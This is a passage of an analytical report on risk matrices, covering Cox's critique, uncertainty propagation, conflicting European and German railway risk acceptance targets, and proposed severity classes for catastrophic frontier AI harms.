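Most of these errors stay within a factor of ten, which is tolerable for a method that grades equipment in steps of that size. But class E, in the last row, has no upper limit, so the matrix is laxer than the line for every accident above 5 FWI, and the gap grows with the size of the accident.

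When both axes have bins, two risks in the same cell can differ by the product of the two bin widths. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, British guidance for military equipment, states that risk varies 100-fold within one cell when each band spans a factor of ten. A class D cell in the Risk Score Matrix spans a factor of ten in severity and √10 in rate, so risk within it can vary about 32-fold (own calculation).

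An open-ended class can even reverse the order of two risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both belong in the highest frequency class, so the matrix ranks them only by the size of a single spill, rating the first Medium and the second High. But the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

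Estimates near a bin's edge cause a different problem. If estimates are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale with bins a factor of ten wide, doubling an estimate moves it into a new bin about 30% of the time. With bins a factor of √10 wide, this rises to 60%, although each move then matters less (own calculation). Krisper gives an example from car engineering of what one such move can change. The standard ISO 26262 grades how often a driver meets a hazardous situation, and its examples put "a few times a year" in one class and "once a month or more often" in the next. Six times a year could go in either. Choosing the less frequent class can lower the required safety level from D to C, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

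Because so much money depends on which side of a bin boundary a risk falls, the estimates may be biased. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, favour estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. It suggests plotting each risk with error bars so that managers can see when it straddles a boundary.

### When a matrix ranks risks wrongly

The best-known critique of risk matrices, Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Most other pairs get the same rating, or ratings that could be in the wrong order.

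Cox then sets out the least that anyone could ask of a matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the argument for a matrix whose axes run from 0 to 1, with risk defined as probability times consequence. Red marks the highest ratings, green the lowest, and yellow anything between. Cox sets three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
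- Betweenness: a line that rises from a green cell to a red one, with probability and consequence both increasing, must pass through a cell of another colour on the way.
- Consistent colouring: a red cell contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in a green cell, and the reverse holds for green. Other cells are yellow if they lie between red and green or overlap the risks of both.

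Weak consistency alone means that a red cell and a green cell can never share an edge. Suppose they sit side by side, with probabilities from 0.33 to 0.67 in both, and consequences up to 0.67 in the green cell and above 0.67 in the red one. A hazard near the green cell's top right corner has a risk of about 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.44, while one near the red cell's bottom left corner has 0.68 × 0.34 = 0.23 (own figures), so the green hazard is riskier. Curves of equal risk slope downwards across the grid, so they cut through any shared edge and cause the same problem. Red also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left column, because those cells contain risks close to zero. A matrix that meets the condition therefore needs at least three colours.

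Together, the three conditions require every cell in the left column and bottom row to be green, and allow no red in the second column or second row. For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours, only one colouring meets all three conditions.

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High probability | green | yellow | red |
| Medium probability | green | yellow | yellow |
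| Low probability | green | green | green |

This is consistent but not cautious enough for a railway. A 30% chance of the worst possible consequence is green, with a risk of 0.30, while a yellow hazard in the middle cell can have a risk as low as 0.12 (own calculation). Many published matrices don't meet Cox's conditions anyway. JPT's *Risk management*, which reviews papers from the oil industry, reports that most of them assigned colours inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

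A matrix can do worse than a coin toss when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's demonstration with a two-by-two matrix and hazards whose frequency equals a constant minus their severity. If the constant is 0.75 and each axis is divided at 0.5, hazards that are low on both axes have risks between 0.125 and 0.141. Hazards that are high on one axis and low on the other are rated higher, at Medium, but their risks are all below 0.125. The matrix therefore misorders every pair made up of one hazard from each group (own calculation), whereas a coin toss would order half of them correctly on average.

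Negative correlation is common because, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out, risk managers work hardest to make severe events rare. A calibrated railway matrix has the same effect. If engineers only just meet each target, their hazards line up along the falling boundary, and the matrix no longer shows which of them most deserves further spending.

To test the problem on real data, Vatanpour and colleagues placed 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood in a matrix. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The matrix rated every infection Low or Medium and put those two groups in the right order, although risks within Low differed by a factor of 1,000. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only after the team added invented infections from a curve fitted to the data. The severities were also judgements, assigned in steps of ten. The test therefore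 supports Cox's complaint that ratings are too coarse more firmly than his complaint that rankings can be worse than chance.

### Logarithmic axes, finer steps and screening

One reply to Cox is to change the axes. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, every railway hazard would sit in the bottom row. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes, which separate hazards better when their risks span a wide range. Lines of equal risk become straight diagonals, and if both axes use the same step, the cells along a diagonal cover the same range of risk. The ban on red in the bottom row also no longer applies if the lowest frequency class has a lower limit, because that row no longer contains risks close to zero. The ban still applies if the lowest class is open-ended, such as "less than once in 180,000 hours" in the American sample matrix for rail operators.

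Logarithmic axes do not remove the problem at shared edges. In the Risk Score Matrix, a class D accident of 1.9 FWI is acceptable at 10⁻⁸ per hour, while a class E accident of 2 FWI is intolerable at 3 × 10⁻⁹. The accepted hazard carries about three times the expected harm of the rejected one (own calculation). Braband would reply that the matrix sets requirements and doesn't rank hazards, so such reversals only mean that the requirements for some equipment are stricter than necessary. This is fair for class D and the lower part of class E, but not for very large accidents, where the matrix is too lax.

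Readers also have to understand the scale. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* presents a Cambridge design whose cells grow with the risk, as they do in the British government's 2020 National Risk Register. People who used the Cambridge design to compare risks answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. The centre counts this as a success, but a decision-maker who relied on the picture alone would still often choose wrongly.

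Finer steps reduce the error within each cell. If both axes use steps of √10 instead of 10, two risks in the same cell differ by at most a factor of 10 instead of 100. But covering the same range then takes about four times as many cells, and estimates cross cell boundaries more often.

A more modest reply is to use the matrix only for screening. The Ministry of Defence recommends it for an early, coarse sift to identify the most significant issues for closer analysis. It advises against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a quantitative target, or as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly want matrices to inform decisions without driving them. Limiting the matrix to screening answers much of Cox's criticism, but AI developers could then no longer use it to settle in advance what is acceptable, which is the use that makes the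 railway matrix interesting to them. Braband's matrix can be used that way because it has an external anchor, fine frequency steps and a narrow scope, but a matrix without those features is safer used for screening.

### Multiplying ranks

A risk priority number is the product of ranks for severity, frequency and how hard a fault is to detect, rather than a cell in a matrix. Krisper objects that these ranks are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. A rank of 4 is worse than a rank of 2, but multiplying the ranks treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has established.

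When risk scores are products of class numbers, renumbering the classes can change which hazard ranks higher. Suppose each axis has five classes. Hazard A is in the lowest severity class and the highest frequency class, while hazard B is in the second-lowest severity class and the middle frequency class. With classes numbered 1 to 5, A scores 1 × 5 = 5 and B scores 2 × 3 = 6, so B ranks higher. Krisper lists 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 as another common numbering. With those numbers, A scores 1 × 16 = 16 and B scores 2 × 4 = 8, so A ranks higher (own example). Both numberings keep the classes in the same order, so on an ordinal scale neither is more correct. If the numbering starts at 0, any hazard in the lowest class on either axis scores zero, however high its class on the other.

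The solution is to make each step in rank represent a fixed factor and to add the ranks, as with Braband's barrier points. With steps of ten, A totals 6 and B totals 5, so A's risk is ten times B's. The Ministry of Defence reproduces a matrix of this kind from international shipping guidelines. But adding works only if the factor is the same at every step. Krisper notes that one severity scale from 1 to 10 in failure mode analysis, a common engineering method that uses risk priority numbers, runs from annoyances through lost functions to safety failures. No constant factor links those steps, so adding the ranks would not help. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* still describes multiplying the ranks as the way traditional matrices produce their scores.

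### How uncertainty grows

Krisper would abandon matrices. The alternative is to estimate each quantity as a range or a probability distribution, combine them by simulating thousands of random draws, and compare the spread of results with the losses the decision-maker will accept. This avoids bin edges and meaningless products, but the inputs remain uncertain, and combining them can increase that uncertainty.

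Braband and Schäbe (2015), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition*, calculate how fast it grows. For two independent quantities X and Y with means μ and standard deviations σ, the variance of their product is

σ²(XY) = σ²(X)·σ²(Y) + μ²(X)·σ²(Y) + μ²(Y)·σ²(X)

In Braband and Schäbe's example, a hazard rate has a standard deviation of 27% of its mean, and a risk reduction factor has one of 30%. Their product has a standard deviation of 41%, about 1.5 times the hazard rate's. A lognormal model, which suits quantities on a logarithmic scale, gives nearly the same result. Braband and Schäbe propose as a rule of thumb that uncertainty grows by about 50% for one addition or multiplication and by about another 30% for each further one, so three operations would roughly double it.

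The rule gives a reason for Braband's narrow steps. If the result of an analysis must fall within one safety integrity level, its inputs must be known more precisely than the width of that level. Steps of √10 allow two or three operations. Braband and Schäbe conclude that two standard methods, the risk graph in the industrial standard IEC 61508 and the risk matrix in ISO 26262, are poorly constructed because their inputs seem to come in steps of ten. They reject simple rules for combining components of one safety level into a system of the next level for the same reason.

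Doubling the error is manageable in their example because the inputs are known to within about 30%. With rougher inputs, the same lognormal arithmetic gives much larger errors. If an analyst multiplies four independent quantities, each known to within a factor of 3 either way, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4 = 9 either way. If each is known only to within a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of 100. Errors that share a cause, such as one expert's optimism, compound in full, so four factors of 3 make the product uncertain by a factor of 81 (own calculations).

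Fully quantitative methods have the same arithmetic problem. Braband and Schäbe observe that published railway risk formulas sometimes sum as many as 50 hazards, each with about five types of accident, and that analysts commonly evaluate them using only the means. The resulting figure looks more exact than a matrix cell but may not be. Krisper also concedes that quantitative methods are as vulnerable as matrices to factors the analyst has overlooked.

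If the uncertainty is carried through properly, though, a decision-maker can see how likely the system is to meet its target, which a matrix doesn't show. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the best estimate is exactly 10⁻⁸, with an uncertainty of a factor of 9 either way. The chance of meeting the target is only 50%. To be 95% sure, the developer would need a best estimate about six times lower, near 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ (own calculation, taking the factor of 9 as a 95% range). A matrix can include such a margin by requiring conservative inputs, but each analyst then decides how conservative to be, and nobody can tell the size of the margin from the result.

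## When anchor points contradict one another

### From one legal criterion to two

European railways have had an anchor point in law since 2009. Under the first version of the common EU method, a failure that could credibly and directly cause a catastrophe needed no further risk reduction if its rate was at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014), a conference paper from the consultancy Lloyd's Register Rail Europe, explains that a common figure was attractive because companies that choose their own matrix boundaries can judge the same risk differently.

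The 2009 text set a single criterion, which covered only catastrophic failures of technical systems, but most railway equipment cannot cause a catastrophe. A train door that opens at the wrong moment endangers the few people standing next to it, and the text gave no rate for that. Van Veen reports that it is often easy to use "10⁻⁹ per X" for other topics too, which applies the number without the conditions that gave it meaning.

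When the EU's rail agency planned to add criteria for less severe accidents, the Swiss and German national railways asked the consultancy EBP to find out what effect the new values would have. EBP's *Impact of the new risk acceptance criteria for technical systems* describes two case studies. The Swiss one was the automatic traction cut-off, which stops a train's motors from driving it. The German one was the "set route" function of an electronic interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes. For each function, EBP compared the requirements on existing systems with those the proposed criteria would produce. Shaha, Geisler and colleagues (2012) wrote about the subject in *Impact assessment of the risk acceptance criteria for technical systems (RAC-TS)*, published in the German signalling journal *Signal+Draht*.

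Comparing old and new requirements is a sensible way to test an anchor before adopting it. If the new figure is far stricter than the one used for equipment with a good safety record, either the new figure is too strict or the good record is partly luck. If the new figure is far laxer, safety could decline even though everybody complies. But two functions are a small sample, and agreement on an interlocking is weak evidence that the figures would agree for doors or brakes.

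The revised rules, Regulation (EU) 2015/1136, contain two "harmonised design targets". Jovicic explains in the rail agency's guide that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour needs no further reduction if the accident typically affects a large number of people and kills several. The limit is 10⁻⁷ if it typically affects a very small number of people and kills at least one. These targets cover only random hardware faults, so the usual controls on systematic failures still apply.

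### Three answers for one death

If the larger accident typically kills five people and the smaller one kills one, the two legal targets imply a risk aversion exponent of log 100 / log 5, or about 2.86, exactly twice the 1.43 of the Risk Score Matrix (own calculation). The table compares the legal targets with Braband's 2012 matrix and with a risk-neutral line through the stricter legal target.

| Typical accident | EU target, per hour | Risk Score Matrix (2012), per hour | Equal expected deaths, per hour |
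| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 death, few people exposed | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 deaths, few people exposed | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 deaths, many people exposed | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The highest answer is 20 times the lowest for a single death and 100 times the lowest for three deaths (own calculations). The gap widens because the matrix moves the three-death accident into its top class while the legal target stays the same.

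The choice of anchor for a one-death hazard could move a product from SIL 2, the second-lowest level of engineering rigour, to SIL 4, the highest. Jovicic notes that SIL 2 is appropriate for a rate of 10⁻⁷, while 5 × 10⁻⁹ falls in the SIL 4 band.

The exponent of 2.86 is less reliable than the spread because it assumes that the regulation's two accidents kill five people and one, and the regulation doesn't specify those death tolls. It classifies accidents mainly by how many people are exposed. Jovicic interprets a "very small number" as typically no more than five and probably no more than three. If the smaller accident kills three people and the larger one five, the exponent is 9. If they kill one and 100, it is 1, which means the legal targets show no risk aversion (own calculations). As with the matrix's 1.43, the result depends mostly on the death tolls the designer assumes.

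The method counts exposed people because an analyst can usually tell whether a failure threatens a whole train or only one doorway, but cannot know the death toll of an accident that has not happened. This gives odd results near the dividing line, because the 10⁻⁹ target applies by default when many people are exposed, even if the analyst expects only one death. To use 10⁻⁷ instead, the proposer must show that several deaths are not credible, for example because trains run slowly there.

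The anchor points disagree partly because Braband's matrix predates the legal target for small accidents. Legislators set that target ten times higher than Braband's figure for a single death.

DIN and VDE have since replaced the earlier edition of the pre-standard with *DIN VDE V 0831-103* (2020), which still uses the Risk Score Matrix. A project may adopt the new edition's example requirements only after showing that it meets the conditions they are based on. The ATO-RISK paper on driverless trains in Oetting and Milius justifies the standard's level of risk on the grounds that it corresponds to the safety of German long-distance railways today, which people already accept. On that reasoning, a laxer EU target for one-death accidents does not justify relaxing the German one.

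### Whether the targets really conflict

Two limits contradict each other only if they serve the same purpose. Jovicic describes the EU figures as the most demanding targets that can be required for mutual recognition, under which one member state accepts a safety assessment made in another. They are neither a national safety level nor a general acceptance criterion for railways. Jovicic adds that nobody can currently define an overall criterion, because railway systems are too complex and varied.

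On this reading, 10⁻⁷ is mainly a trade rule. A country can't keep out a foreign door controller by demanding 10⁻⁸ unless it needs the stricter target to maintain its existing level of safety and sets it through a national rule notified to the EU. A manufacturer may still build a better controller. A proposer who isn't seeking mutual recognition may use a laxer target after showing that the existing level of safety will be maintained. That level therefore limits departures in both directions, and the published figures are used in its place when products cross borders.

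This removes much of the conflict. Germany can keep 10⁻⁸ as a domestic design rule while the EU uses 10⁻⁷ as the strictest target one country may impose on another's product. But the regulation also provides that a risk at the target "does not have to be reduced further", which makes the target a criterion for acceptance. A German assessor still has to accept or reject a foreign product at 5 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the EU figure but not the German one.

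According to Jovicic, the EU targets correspond to current railway safety levels, and the paper in Oetting and Milius makes the same claim about the German matrix. They could both be right if German equipment is safer than the European norm, or if barriers outside the equipment account for the difference. At level crossings, a single point for barriers narrows the gap from a factor of ten to about three. If neither explanation holds, at least one of the claims is wrong, and finding out which would require records of equipment failures.

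### Units, scope, data and values

Railways also use three broader rules for accepting risk, which EN 50126 describes. These rules conflict with the design targets, and with one another, for different reasons.

- **GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.
- **MEM**, minimum endogenous mortality, compares a new system with the death rate from natural causes in the age group where it is lowest, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year for children and young teenagers. A technical system may add at most a twentieth of this, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.
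- **ALARP**, a British rule, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Below an upper limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost too much for the safety they bring.

A conflict of units arises when two anchors measure different things. MEM limits a person's risk of death from a whole system to 10⁻⁵ per year, while the stricter EU target limits failures of one function to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, so the apparent gap of four orders of magnitude is not a like-for-like comparison. If a passenger spends 500 hours a year on trains, and a function's failure always causes an accident that kills a tenth of those on board, a function that just meets the EU target adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the passenger's yearly risk of death. The two anchors would agree for a train with 200 such functions, which would exactly reach the MEM limit, but a train with 2,000 would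 exceed that limit tenfold even though every function met its target (own calculation).

Matching numbers can mislead in the same way. Van Veen finds the EU's 10⁻⁹ criterion "quite consistent" with a Dutch limit of 10⁻⁹ per exposure hour for the risk of accidents that kill groups of people along dangerous-goods routes. But the Dutch limit covers a whole route, while the EU criterion covers a single function. If 500 functions along one route could each cause such an accident and each just met the EU criterion, the route's total risk would be 500 times the Dutch limit (own calculation).

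Anchor points expressed in the same units can still conflict because they differ in scope. GAMAB judges a system as a whole, so a new system may be worse in one respect if it is better in others. In a hypothetical example, an old system has two functions that each fail dangerously at 10⁻⁸ per hour, and each failure kills one person. In its replacement, one function fails at 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and the other at 2 × 10⁻⁹. The total has fallen by 15%, so the replacement passes GAMAB, but it fails a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour applied to each function. Neither rule is mistaken, since a buyer of complete railways has reason to judge the total, whereas a supplier of one component can only answer for that component.

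The German VDE pre-standard for semi-quantitative methods lists "at least equal safety" and the EU's 10⁻⁹ criterion one after the other in its chapter on risk acceptance. An engineer can satisfy one but not the other, especially when the existing system is much safer or much less safe than 10⁻⁹.

In a conflict of data, people agree on the rule but disagree about a fact. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) treats the human driver as a reference system under the EU method, so a driverless train would have to be at least as safe as a driver. The ATO-RISK team estimated human error with two methods, and the results differed by a factor of up to 100 for objects that might or might not be obstacles. The same principle therefore produces two different anchors. Observing real drivers, rather than debating principles, would narrow this range.

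Even perfect data would not resolve conflicts of values. A manufacturer that meets the EU target may stop there, while under ALARP it must consider whether one more improvement is worth its price. Suppose that 10,000 units of a device run continuously for 30 years, each failing at exactly the target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and that every failure kills five people. They would cause about 2.6 accidents and 13 deaths. A modification that halves the failure rate for £500 a unit would cost about £760,000 per death prevented. This is well below the £1.14 million that British road planners were using around 2002, so ALARP would call for the modification, but the EU target would not. At £1,000 a unit, the cost would be about £1.5 million per death prevented. This is above the road figure but below the £3.46 million that British railways then applied to accidents with several deaths, so two supporters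 of ALARP could disagree about whether to make the modification (own calculations).

MEM and the design targets also differ in their values. MEM limits the risk to each individual, so a death counts the same whether the accident is large or small. In a fixed population of passengers, equal individual risk means equal expected deaths, and so an exponent of 1. A regulator who wants a higher exponent has to reopen the dispute about risk aversion.

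### Five ways out

The table shows five common responses applied to the same conflict. The smaller accident is assumed to cause one death with few people exposed, and the larger to cause five deaths with many exposed (own calculations).

| Response | Limit for 1 death, per hour | Limit for 5 deaths, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the strictest anchor | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Rank anchors by authority, law first | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
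| Fit a compromise line to the legal targets, α = 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Leave a band undecided | accept up to 5 × 10⁻⁹, reject above 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Use separate matrices | 10⁻⁷ for mutual recognition, 10⁻⁸ for German signalling | 10⁻⁹ in both |

**Following the strictest anchor** looks safe because it breaches none of the others, and nobody has to decide which one is right. If 10,000 level crossings each just met a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ hazards per hour instead of 10⁻⁷, they would produce fewer than one hazard every two years instead of nearly nine a year.

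But a strict requirement on new equipment can keep worse equipment in service. Suppose the existing crossings fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Replacements that achieve 10⁻⁷ are ready now, and ones that achieve 5 × 10⁻⁹ would take another five years. Waiting for the better replacements causes about 394 additional hazards. Once installed, they prevent about eight hazards a year compared with the ones available now, so it takes about 47 years to offset the additional hazards (own calculation). The result would be different if the existing equipment were nearly as good as the replacement, or if there were none and the alternative was to do without the new system.

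The strictest anchor also gets stricter as people propose more anchors. Suppose anchors scatter at random around the level society would accept, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The strictest of two then lies on average about 4 times below that level, and the strictest of ten about 35 times below it (own calculation). Someone who wants a tighter limit only has to find a stricter precedent. This matters little with three anchors from one industry, but a good deal when designers collect anchors from many fields, as they do in proposals for AI.

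**Ranking anchors by authority** produces a definite answer that a company can defend in court. The law ranks above the pre-standard, which ranks above an analyst's extrapolation. This method works well as long as the designer applies the higher-ranking rule only to the cases it covers. For example, the EU design targets don't apply to purely mechanical parts such as axles, to organisational changes, or to failures that can injure people but not kill them.

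Only the two legal targets have legal authority, so a line drawn through them has none between or beyond those points. Extending the line also causes problems. With an exponent of 2.86, it gives 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ per hour at 100 deaths, about 5,000 times stricter than the 10⁻⁹ the law requires there. At 0.1 FWI, roughly one serious injury, it would permit a failure every 19 months (own calculations).

**Fitting a compromise line** between the two targets makes the limits too lax for the worst accidents and needlessly strict for smaller ones. At an exponent of 1, the 10⁻⁷ target implies 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per hour and the 10⁻⁹ target implies 5 × 10⁻⁹. Their average on a logarithmic scale is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. This gives a limit of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the catastrophic class, which is 4.5 times the legal limit, and a limit for one death that is 4.5 times stricter than the law requires.

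A line with a free exponent appears to fit better. If the designer adds the matrix's 10⁻⁸ for one death and fits all three points, the line has an exponent of 2.15 and gives 10⁻⁹ at five deaths and 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ at one. The value at one death is almost exactly the German code's figure for level crossings, but only by coincidence, because the fitted line includes no credit for barriers.

The result of averaging also depends on which anchors count as separate. The matrix's target for its top class comes from the legal criterion, so a designer who enters both counts the same evidence twice. In the risk-neutral fit, this mistake alone would lower the limit for one death from 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ (own calculation). Compromise lines suit independent measurements of one quantity, such as several studies of how often drivers miss a signal, but not a legal limit, because a designer who averages the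 limit with something else is no longer obeying it.

**Leaving a band undecided** shows the disagreement more openly. A one-death hazard at 5 × 10⁻⁹ or below satisfies every anchor, and one above 10⁻⁷ satisfies none. In the Risk Score Matrix, the rows for 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸ would be undecided, and the other six would keep a clear verdict. Many ordinary matrices already have a middle zone like this, and van Veen describes ALARP as a common way to decide how to handle the risks in it.

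Uncertainty in the estimates quickly widens the undecided range beyond the band itself. If an analyst knows a failure rate only to within a factor of 9 either way, the whole uncertainty range lies below the band only when the best estimate is under 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and above it only when the best estimate exceeds 9 × 10⁻⁷. Between those figures, a span of more than three orders of magnitude, the matrix does not settle the decision (own calculation).

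Someone must also decide what happens while the rating is undecided. Railways need acceptance before a train can run, so the train stays in the depot until the rating is settled. AI companies usually need no prior approval, so they could release a model while its rating is still undecided. A band therefore needs a default, a named person who decides, and a list of evidence that would settle the rating.

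**Using separate matrices** lets each setting keep its own anchors. For example, VDE's annexes contain both the Risk Score Matrix and a risk graph calibrated for urban and local railways. A risk graph is a decision tree that leads from questions about severity, exposure and avoidance to a safety requirement. Each method can then match practice in its own field, and neither has to average the anchors for street trams and high-speed trains.

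With separate matrices, the result depends on which one is used. A tram-train runs on both city streets and main lines, so either matrix could apply, and its manufacturer has an interest in the laxer one. Someone other than the manufacturer should therefore decide where each matrix applies, before any particular product depends on that decision. Separate matrices also make it harder to see the total risk, because a tram-train passenger faces hazards assessed under both on one journey.

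### Sorting the conflict before settling it

The five responses work best on different kinds of conflict, so a designer should find out why the anchors disagree before choosing one. If the anchors use different units, the designer should convert them to a common unit. If they differ in scope, the designer should use separate matrices or set aside any anchor that was never meant for the case. Averaging conflicting data is reasonable if the sources are independent and the range of uncertainty stays visible. Only someone with the authority to decide can settle a conflict of values, and the matrix can include an undecided band until they do.

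For German signalling, this treatment reduces the twentyfold spread for a single death to a factor of 2. The three figures already share a unit, failures of one function per operating hour, but the 10⁻⁷ target has a different scope because it is the strictest target one country may demand of another's product. That leaves the matrix's 10⁻⁸ and the risk-neutral 5 × 10⁻⁹, which differ by less than one row of the matrix because of the choice of exponent. A designer using the printed rows would have to choose between 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁹, but would need no new data to do so.

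For a door controller sold across Europe, the sorting again gives 10⁻⁷, and the two answers still differ by a factor of ten. They differ because EU legislators chose to limit what each country may demand, so that equipment approved in one can be used in the others. Whether a common market justifies that difference is a question of values, which more precise failure rates wouldn't settle, though they would show how much safety is at stake.

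## Severity and likelihood bins for frontier AI

### From five deaths to everyone

The railway limits compared so far concern accidents that kill between one and about five people. Braband's highest severity class starts at 2 FWI and has no upper limit, but the number of passengers a train can carry limits the possible deaths. Frontier AI developers worry about harms such as engineered diseases, attacks on power grids and systems that escape human control, which could kill thousands, millions or all 8 billion people alive. If each class still spanned a factor of ten, as on the railway, the range from 2 to 8 billion deaths would need ten classes where Braband has one (own calculation).

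Developers mostly set a single threshold for catastrophic harm and don't grade harms above it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave nearly the same figures for catastrophic risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by safety researchers at the University of York, quotes a definition by Clymer and colleagues of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

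| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per death implied (own calculation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions | about 100 million |
| Anthropic (2023) | thousands dead | hundreds of billions | about 100 million |
| Clymer and colleagues | thousands dead | billions | about 1 million |
| California | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than 1 billion | about 20 million |

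These definitions disagree more about money than about deaths. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic under the definitions of Clymer and colleagues and California, but would fall far short of OpenAI's level. California counts a serious injury the same as a death, while the EU's railway measure counts it as a tenth of one, so 51 serious injuries would pass California's threshold but equal only 5.1 railway deaths (own calculation). A designer needs a common unit before drawing class boundaries.

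The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It sets no death toll for any of them. Signatories must estimate both probability and severity. They may present the result as a matrix, in words or in ranges of percentages and euros, but each developer chooses its own bins.

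Using a single threshold also conflates a hazard with its outcome. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, where a system pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Following railway practice would avoid this confusion, because the hazard record lists a condition whatever its consequences, and the analyst classifies them afterwards.

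Braband would then class the hazard by its typical bad outcome, which is risky for AI. Suppose that of 100 attempts to make a pathogen with a model's help, 90 harm nobody, nine kill ten people each and one kills a million. The typical bad outcome is ten deaths, but the nine attempts that end that way account for less than 0.01% of the expected deaths (own calculation). An AI matrix should therefore list such a hazard once for each severity class it could reach, each with its own likelihood.

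The following classes are one way to cover the range (own proposal, with invented examples).

| Class | Deaths | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | fewer than 10 | A patient dies after following a chatbot's advice |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | A cyberattack shuts down a region's hospitals |
| 3 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Sabotage releases toxic gas near a city |
| 4 | 100,000 to 10 million | An engineered disease spreads through several countries |
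| 5 | 10 million to 1 billion | An engineered disease causes a severe pandemic |
| 6 | 1 billion to everyone | Civilisation collapses or humanity dies out |

Each severity class spans a factor of 100, except those at the ends. This is much coarser than a railway matrix, but few people could say whether a future pandemic would kill 20 million or 200 million. Doubling an estimate would change its class only about 15% of the time, compared with 30% if each class spanned a factor of 10. The drawback is that two hazards with the same class and the same likelihood could differ 100-fold in risk (own calculations).

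### Closing the top class

A top class that began at "thousands of deaths" and had no upper limit would have the same weakness as Braband's open-ended class, but on a far larger scale. It would require the same safeguards against 2,000 deaths as against the death of everyone, a toll four million times higher (own calculation).

Feakins and colleagues raise a more fundamental difficulty. If releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. Multiplying that by any probability above zero gives infinite risk, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance would receive the same rating, and no safeguard could improve it. Withholding the model would not improve the rating either if a competitor's model also carried some chance of catastrophe.

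Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, the person responsible for a risk may accept it once reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. This works only if severity is finite, so someone has to set a maximum severity before applying ALARP. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, even a tiny cut in its probability is worth any sum of money.

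The number of people alive provides one such ceiling. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion prevents eight expected deaths, which would be worth about £9 million at the £1.14 million per death that British road planners used around 2002. Cutting it by one in a million would be worth about £9 billion (own calculations). People who also count future generations would use larger sums, but a developer could still compare those sums with the cost of a safeguard. Anyone who thinks no number of ordinary deaths compares with extinction can't use this method. It would make more sense for them to set a separate probability limit for extinction and not multiply it by anything.

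### What safety benchmarks record

Much of the evidence that developers have before a release comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels with earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 relied on their designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. For 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was the share of tests the model passed or failed.

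A developer therefore can't fill in the severity axis from most benchmark scores. A 2% failure rate could mean that the model insulted someone in each failed test or that it explained how to make a nerve agent. The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of risks. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of them tested for risks that researchers already understood, and only two were designed to find entirely unforeseen ones.

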